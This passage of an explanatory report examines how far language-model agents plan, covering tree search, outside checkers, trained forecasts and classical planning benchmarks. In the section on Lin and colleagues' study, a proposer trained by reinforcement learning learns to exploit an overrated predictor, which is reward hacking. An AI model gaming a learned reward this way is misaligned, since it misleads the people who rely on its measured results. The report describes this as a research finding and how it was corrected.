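As in the commute scaffold, ordinary code makes the comparison and ensures that the choice depends on it. These are the two conditions for which evidence inside language models is weakest. The network mainly supplies predictions and judgements of value.

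*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that RAP uses the same model to propose steps, predict states and calculate rewards. The three roles may therefore share mistakes. If the model wrongly associates a button with saving a draft, it may propose pressing the button, predict a saved draft and give that result a high reward. The choice would then look well considered, even though the search had added no evidence about what the button does.

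### Language models as simulators

WebDreamer directly tests whether better predictions lead to better choices by changing the model that predicts how web pages will change. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, brought no benefit on two of the three benchmarks. Gu and colleagues then trained it on 3.1 million web interactions to make Dreamer-7B. To produce this data, a program clicked and typed on websites, and a larger model described what changed between the screenshots before and after each action. Dreamer-7B came close to GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

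The comparison is good evidence that WebDreamer's choices depend on predicted consequences. It also suggests that a model can learn what actions do from data about actions and their results, in addition to general text. However, task success measures the accuracy of predictions only indirectly. A wrong prediction does no harm if the best action still gets the top score, and a mostly correct prediction can lead to a bad choice if it misses the one detail that matters.

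Errors can build up over several steps because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, the chance that a whole sequence is correct is

$$0.95^d$$

for $d$ steps. That is 74% for six steps and 54% for twelve. Zidan and colleagues list such compounding errors among the main unsolved problems of world models in general.

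Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer worked best when it predicted only one step ahead. More of the planning then depends on a single judgement, the model's rating of how likely the predicted page is to lead to success.

RAP also solves fewer problems as the required plans get longer. With the larger Llama-2 70B, ten runs per problem and prompt examples drawn from problems of any length, it solved 74% of Blocksworld problems that required six actions, 48% at eight, 17% at ten and 9% at twelve. Longer plans require more correct predictions, but they also give the program many more paths to search, so the decline can't be attributed to prediction errors alone.

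A search for the action with the highest predicted value can also pick one that the model overrates, and a wider search finds more overrated actions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, where they used a language model to predict the results of AI experiments. A second model proposed changes to how small language models are trained, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for proposals with high predicted gains. They estimated that actually testing every proposal could have taken over a million GPU-hours.

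The predictor's prompt contained records of 100 real experiments, and at first its rankings of proposals were useful. When those records stayed fixed, the rankings eventually became worse than random, because training had shifted the proposals towards ones the predictor overrated. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by periodically running the top-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the prompt. A language model can therefore be a useful simulator even if its predictions aren't accurate enough to optimise against indefinitely.

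### An outside checker

Kambhampati and colleagues propose a framework called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates a plan and an outside checker decides whether to accept it. If the plan fails, the program returns the errors to the model and prompts it for another. In Blocksworld, for example, the checker can apply the exact rules to each action in turn and test whether the last state meets the goal.

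The checker then supplies the prediction of consequences, which RAP leaves to the model. Even a model that proposed plans purely from habit could be useful in such a system. Every plan that the system accepts is correct according to the checker's rules, but there is no guarantee that the model will propose a correct one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

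$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 96%, compared with 1.5% when $p = 0.001$. Feedback from the checker may improve later attempts, but only if the model uses it.

This design is strong where people can write down the rules. Nobody can write a program that correctly predicts the result of every click on the web, so WebDreamer needs a language model's fallible predictions. The two methods can also work together. For example, a model could predict which purchase best suits the user while ordinary code blocks any order above a fixed price.

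### A predictive core and an engineered runtime

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more general split that also exists in agents without a search program. The network is a *predictive core*, trained mostly to predict text. The *engineered runtime* is the software around it that builds prompts, stores memories, runs tools and determines when to stop or retry. The paper calls the boundary a "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind and body, but makes no claim about whether the core has a mind.

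The model and the runtime communicate through text and structured commands, so anything the model can't express in this form doesn't reach the runtime. In WebDreamer, a slightly promising page and a very promising one may both get the rating "on track". Averaging several ratings recovers some of the difference, but only if the model's answers vary in a way that reflects its uncertainty.

The interface also makes it harder to determine what the network can do. The paper warns that small changes to prompts, memory formats or tools can greatly alter an agent's behaviour. A poor result may therefore come from the runtime rather than the network, and a better runtime can suddenly reveal an ability the network already had. In RAP, for example, the LLaMA model nearly always failed to write a four-action plan directly, but the same model's predictions were good enough for a search program to find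 one in most cases.

By contrast, the paper says that prediction in brains developed to improve the control of action, but it does not conclude that artificial agents must copy this arrangement. Keeping control in the runtime lets people record actions, restrict tools and change the stopping rules without retraining the network. Moving more control into the network may make agents more robust, but it also makes them harder to inspect. Even a readable search tree shows only which rating led to a choice, not why the model gave that rating.

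### Search programs and reasoning models

The gains from RAP, Tree of Thoughts and WebDreamer were measured against older models, such as LLaMA-33B, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Today's reasoning models already do some of this searching in their own text, and frontier models can solve Blocksworld problems much harder than those RAP was tested on without a search program.

None of the three original studies compares its program with a modern reasoning model, so their percentages don't show how much the same search would add today. Search probably adds least where the model can already detect and correct mistakes in its written reasoning. A program still has clear advantages when an action is irreversible, when an exact checker exists, or when people need a guarantee that the agent considers several options, but these advantages have to justify the extra model calls.

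### Training the look-ahead into the model

Lin and colleagues' proposing model learned from another model's predictions, but it doesn't need that model to make new proposals. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to write its own forecast before it acts. They trained Youtu-LLM-2B, a small model from the Chinese company Tencent, in three stages.

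The first stage, called *mid-training*, comes between general training on text and the final tuning for particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 billion tokens of agents' work and inserted forecasts into some of the research and maths records. They showed a larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, how each record continued and instructed it to write the forecasts without revealing facts the agent had yet to find. Each forecast includes the expected steps, the missing information and an estimated chance of success.

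In the second stage, about 4,000 search examples and 2,000 maths examples taught the model to write forecasts in a fixed format before acting. The third stage was reinforcement learning. It rewarded correct answers, forecasts whose keywords later appeared in the actual run, and accurate confidence. The reward for confidence was

$$R = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated chance of success and $I$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states 90% gets 0.99 if it turns out to be right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If it states 10% and is wrong, it loses only 0.01. The training also gave actions a small extra reward when the stated confidence was high.

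The tests covered seven sets of questions that required searching Wikipedia and three years of AIME, the mathematics competition used to test R1-Zero.

| Training before and during reinforcement learning | Search questions correct | AIME, average over 30 attempts | AIME, solved at least once in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 46.1% | 28.0% | 52.2% |
| Forecasts from the second stage only | 47.0% | 28.0% | 51.1% |
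| Forecasts in mid-training only | 45.2% | 27.8% | 56.6% |
| Forecasts in both, ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.1% | 28.4% | 55.5% |
| All three stages | 50.6% | 29.5% | 60.0% |

The full method had the highest score on all three averages, but the gain in maths was small. A rival method for training world models scored 48.4% on search and solved 57.8% of the 90 AIME problems at least once, two fewer than the full method.

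Zhang and colleagues call the weak results without mid-training a *format-capability gap*. Before reinforcement learning, the model that had learned forecasts only in the second stage used the right format in over 99% of its search responses but answered slightly fewer questions than a model without forecasts. When asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, it wrote that a search would provide a direct answer and gave its plan 100% confidence. After mid-training with forecasts, it planned to look for a character's name and check again if the results were ambiguous. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning works better when a model already has some of the behaviour it needs.

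It is less clear whether the trained model uses its predictions. The best evidence comes from comparing the two versions that had forecasts in mid-training and then ordinary reinforcement learning. The one that also learned to write forecasts before acting scored 49.1% on search, and the other scored 45.2%. However, the two had different tuning examples, and before reinforcement learning, forecasts made responses on search tasks about 18% longer. The benefit could come from writing a plan or reasoning at greater length, even if the predicted results made no difference.

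The ablations don't settle whether the model's forecasts affect its actions. Removing the reward for forecasts that came true lowered the search score only from 50.6% to 50.1%, but this tests the effect of a reward during training. No experiment changed a forecast in the trained model to see whether its next action also changed. One could replace "the search will identify the singer" with "the search will return only concert listings" and check whether the model chose a different query.

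Many of the forecasts in the published examples list the agent's next steps, such as searching for a name and then verifying it, but include little about what the search engine will return. They usually describe one plan rather than comparing several. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the model carries out full counterfactual reasoning. Their method teaches a model to write down an expected course of action and estimate its chance of success, but the evidence doesn't show that the model chooses that course because of the outcome it predicts.

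## Classical planning benchmarks from 2022 to 2026

Classical planning tasks are a strict test of prediction, because a single impossible action makes a whole plan invalid. Language models failed most of these tasks until 2024, and researchers often cited the failures as evidence that such models can't plan. By 2026, the best model solved slightly more hard competition tasks than the best specialised planning programs. The model can clearly produce valid plans, but checking their validity provides little evidence of how it finds them.

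### A task with three blocks

A classical planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. In Blocksworld, the problem on which Hao and colleagues tested RAP, a robot hand moves one block at a time:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
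| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C is on block A, blocks A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent that starts with "A on B" will move C to the table and put A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B.

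Each action changes the state in a way that the rules fix completely:

$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the state before action $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the state after it. The function $\gamma$ corresponds to $P(s' \mid s, a)$ in the planning formula, except that each action has only one possible result. If an action's preconditions don't hold, $\gamma$ is undefined. A plan is valid if $\gamma$ is defined at every step and the last state meets the goal. A program called a *validator* can check this exactly.

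Researchers usually write the tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation. The PDDL description gives the rules of the world, as the list of edges did in the star graphs, so a model doesn't need to know beforehand what the actions do.

Searching through every possibility quickly becomes impractical as blocks are added. Three blocks can form 13 arrangements of towers, five can form 501, and ten can form about 59 million.

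A model may also solve a task because it looks familiar. Blocksworld is a textbook problem, and words such as "unstack" suggest what to do even without the rules. Researchers therefore *obfuscate* tasks by replacing the names consistently, so that `(unstack c a)` might become `(k4t p9 w2)`. The rules and the shortest plans stay the same, and a classical planner does as well as before. A model should do worse if it depends on familiar words instead of working from the rules.

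Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, ran a controlled version of this test on Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model. They gave it the same 40 Blocksworld tasks each time, with more and more of the action and relation names scrambled. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half scrambled and 40% with all scrambled. The tasks were otherwise identical, so the scrambling must have caused the drop.

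A drop in performance when names are obfuscated shows that meaningful names help the model, but it doesn't prove that the model had memorised plans. Meaningful names also make a long calculation easier to keep track of, for people as well as models, so they may help the model avoid slips while working out a plan.

### The weak results up to 2025

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues created *PlanBench* (2022) to test whether language models can plan and reason about change. GPT-4, the better of the two models in its published evaluation, failed most of the Blocksworld test cases. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved about 34% of Blocksworld problems.

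Two years after PlanBench first appeared, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of Blocksworld tasks. The study also tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On Mystery Blocksworld, an obfuscated version, o1 solved 247 of 600 tasks after seeing one example. With random names and no example, it solved 224 of 600. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every task in both sets. On Mystery Blocksworld, o1 took about 300 times as long per task as the planner.

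These results seemed to fit the constant-time argument of Kambhampati and colleagues, who used such failures to argue for pairing a model with an outside checker. But scores were already rising. In mid-2025, Goebel and Zips tested nine models on 93 problems from five domains (*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*). The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, each solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two problems. The problems came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, so the models may have seen some solutions in training.

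### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), an Apple paper that drew wide attention in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

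Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but the models began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. In all four puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to about zero as the problems got harder. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of their token budget left. The models failed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

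*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributed the models' failures to the answer format. In its preliminary tests, several models wrote programs that print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of listing all 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. It also argued that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a simple rule determines each move in the puzzle.

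A further reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river by boat without breaking rules about who may be left together. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so failing those puzzles was no evidence against a model.

Neither reply explains all the failures. A list of 255 moves fits easily within the models' 64,000-token limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, so a model can write one from memory without planning.

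For the same reason, the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for showing that models can't plan. Someone who knows the rule has no options to compare and only has to apply it hundreds of times without a mistake. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble with this long execution, not with finding a method. But a small, constant chance of a mistake at each move can't fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

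### New tasks from a planning competition

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most thorough comparison between language models and planners. It came out in November 2025 and was expanded in 2026 to include newer models. The study generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, which reduces the risk that a model has seen the answers. The tasks were also far harder than PlanBench's, where Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The largest new Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

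Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a search program. A validator checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, however long. For comparison, three classical planners ran with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google, solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as the planner LAMA with 204. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. With only one attempt per task, Gemini's 11-task lead over Scorpion Maidu could be partly luck, but the rise from zero to over 200 tasks is too large for luck to explain.

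| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serve sandwiches, respecting allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (take lift passengers to their floors) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
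| Rovers (planetary rovers collect and send data) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, then tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliver packages by vehicle) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

The planners still did better in four domains when the tasks used the standard names. They solved every Miconic task, and the best planner solved more than twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini did. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions.

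Planners also need much less computing power. They run on a single processor core and often find a plan within seconds, whereas a frontier model needs a large cluster of specialised chips. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, takes up over 1,000 GiB of memory. Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues say planners keep a decisive advantage at this.

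Obfuscation had much less effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on earlier models. Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.7%, and came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about 41% fewer, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the remaining losses as confirming that progress depends on world knowledge, not symbolic search. That interpretation fits DeepSeek-R1 better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 94% of its score on obfuscated tasks. A system that did search could also lose a few tasks, because meaningless strings are harder to track. Gemini wrote substantially more reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit.

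Results on PlanBench have shifted in the same direction, though less evenly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models working alone with the same models in a system that translates a task into PDDL and passes it to a planner. On Mystery Blocksworld, the planner raised GPT-5.4's score from 33% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% with or without it. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% across four PlanBench tasks, compared with 77% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. This gap may come from settings such as how long each model reasoned, so one model's low score under one configuration is weak evidence of what language models can do.

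### A general recipe or a search

Corrêa and colleagues found a mix of general problem-solving and domain-specific methods in Gemini's reasoning. In Blocksworld, the model often moved every block to the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This method solves every Blocksworld task without comparing plans, and each action is possible as long as the model always takes the top block.

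The price is wasted moves. Suppose B is already on C, and only A is missing from the top of the tower. Two actions are enough, but the recipe takes six, because it first puts B on the table and later puts it back. Even so, it never needs more than

$$4(n-1)$$

actions for $n$ blocks, since it moves each block at most twice, each move takes two actions, and at least one block starts on the table and at least one ends there. For 477 blocks the limit is 1,904 actions. The plan grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the number of possible arrangements explodes.

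A short program that follows the recipe would solve all 45 Blocksworld tasks, including the 16 that Scorpion Maidu missed. Scorpion Maidu searches because it has to work for any domain and has no such recipe. Gemini's higher Blocksworld score is therefore not evidence that it searches better than a planner. It may have learned, or be able to derive, a method that makes search unnecessary.

Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this more closely. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld tasks in which it had to find certain target blocks and stack them. Each target was in a different tower, and the lowest one was already in place on the table. The shortest plan then has length

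$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(k-1)$$

where $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of target $b$, and $k$ is the number of targets. Clearing each covering block takes two actions, and so does stacking each target after the first. With two targets under three and four blocks, for example, the shortest plan has $6 + 8 + 2 = 16$ actions. This formula describes a recipe too: clear each target, then stack them. A model that follows it finds the shortest plan without considering any other.

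Bohnet and colleagues' figures show that many of Gemini's plans were longer than necessary, although they write that its plans track the theoretical optimum almost perfectly. In the series where the number of targets grew, the model solved about 58% of the tasks but only 21% with a shortest plan. When two targets were in the same tower, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% with a shortest plan, and its valid plans were roughly 25–35% too long. The researchers suggest that it fell back on a less efficient way of clearing towers. This would be expected from a learned procedure that suits separate towers but works less well when the targets get in each other's way.

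Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, on both small and large tasks. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model simulates the task step by step, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out a repeated pattern of actions. Following a recipe also takes a constant number of tokens per step, while a search that kept trying and rejecting alternatives would usually need more as the options multiplied.

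Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the tasks as abstract graphs, without the word "block" and with operations such as detaching a node from its parent. Gemini still solved large tasks in this form, though it began to fail intermittently at around 90 targets, earlier than in ordinary Blocksworld. To solve them, it must have connected its method to rules that it had probably never seen in that form.

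### Recognising a domain behind random names

Random names don't always hide a familiar problem. In its reasoning on the obfuscated competition tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure. For example, it recognised a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. Once the model has identified a domain, it can use whatever it learned about that domain in training, which the obfuscation was meant to prevent.

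Corrêa and colleagues never found the model naming the domain in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner. With random names, it solved 134 tasks in these four domains, down from 141, and 97 in the four it recognised, down from 104. It lost seven tasks in each group. If its success with random names depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost many more in the domains it didn't name, so recognition can't account for most of that success.

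This is good evidence against simple recall, with two reservations. First, according to Bohnet and colleagues, Google's public interface shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the model may have recognised a domain even if the summary doesn't include this. Second, gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. In Transport, Gemini solved four more tasks with random names than with real ones, which shows how much its results vary by chance.

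Even a model that has never seen a domain may not need to search. In Miconic, the lift can fetch one passenger, take them to the right floor and then fetch the next. In Spanner, the agent can pick up every spanner on its way to the gate. A model can work out such procedures from the rules, which requires some understanding of what each action changes. It then only has to follow the procedure, without comparing plans.

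Sokoban is a better test of look-ahead, because no simple rule avoids every push that makes a level unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of these tasks with real names and 14 with random ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini's score is respectable, but Sokoban is one of the domains it recognised.

The benchmarks therefore support some of the four conditions better than others. The model must represent the goal, since its plan has to fit a goal it has never seen. Valid plans of several hundred steps also make it likely that the model predicts at least some effects of its actions, though a model following a reliable recipe has to predict less. It is much less certain that the model compares alternatives, because a validator checks only the finished plan. For the same reason, a score can't show that the model's predictions caused its choice.

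A variation on the task could test whether the model is following a recipe or searching for a plan. If the table had room for only three towers, the model could no longer move every block to the table, and would have to work out which blocks it could safely put on top of others. If it kept starting with the old recipe, that would be evidence of a habit. A change of approach from the first move would mean that it must have taken the new limit into account when it chose.

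### Tool-using agents

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared models that write a complete plan with agents that carry out one action at a time. The agents could use tools to read the task and inspect the current state. An impossible action ended the attempt, as it might in a hospital or a data centre.

Acting is provably no harder than writing out a plan, because an agent can read the task, work out the whole plan and then execute it. Yet all four models did worse as agents. The best, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks by writing out a plan and 40% by acting. Most failed attempts ended with an impossible action, but the agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. They seem to have committed to single steps before they had a plan, based on predictions that were often wrong.

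Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. An exhaustive search would find that no plan works, but a system following a familiar procedure can start without checking whether a plan exists. The missed cases are therefore more consistent with habit than with search, although a system that searched only a few options would miss them too.

The study tested prompting methods designed for ordinary language models, so it left out reasoning models, which may well behave differently. One of the methods, Tree of Thoughts, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

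*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on more realistic work. Its 4,209 cases require a model to plan with tools, often with images or video. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of the main tasks, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o. A language model graded the plans, so these figures are less reliable than results checked by a validator.

Adding tools that looked relevant but weren't needed lowered GPT-5's success rate from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 77.2% to 69.9%, on the tasks used for this comparison. An unnecessary tool doesn't make the original plan any worse, so an agent that compared outcomes accurately should ignore it. The agent in the grid world that picked up a useless key made a similar mistake. Extra tools did much less harm when the models planned only the next step or few steps after seeing earlier results, with GPT-5's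 success rate falling by 6.7 percentage points.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures competence on longer tasks, many of them in software. It first records how long skilled people take on each task. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for it, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The value $h$ is the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of four hours and $\beta = 1$, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

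The time horizon is useful because it puts very different models on one scale, but it measures how long tasks take humans, not how far ahead a model looks. One agent might work through a four-hour programming job by predicting what each change would do and choosing the best. Another might make the most familiar change, run the tests, read the error message and repeat this a hundred times. If both finish the same jobs, they get the same horizon. Limiting how often they could run the tests would help distinguish them, because the second agent has to run the tests to learn what the first one predicts.
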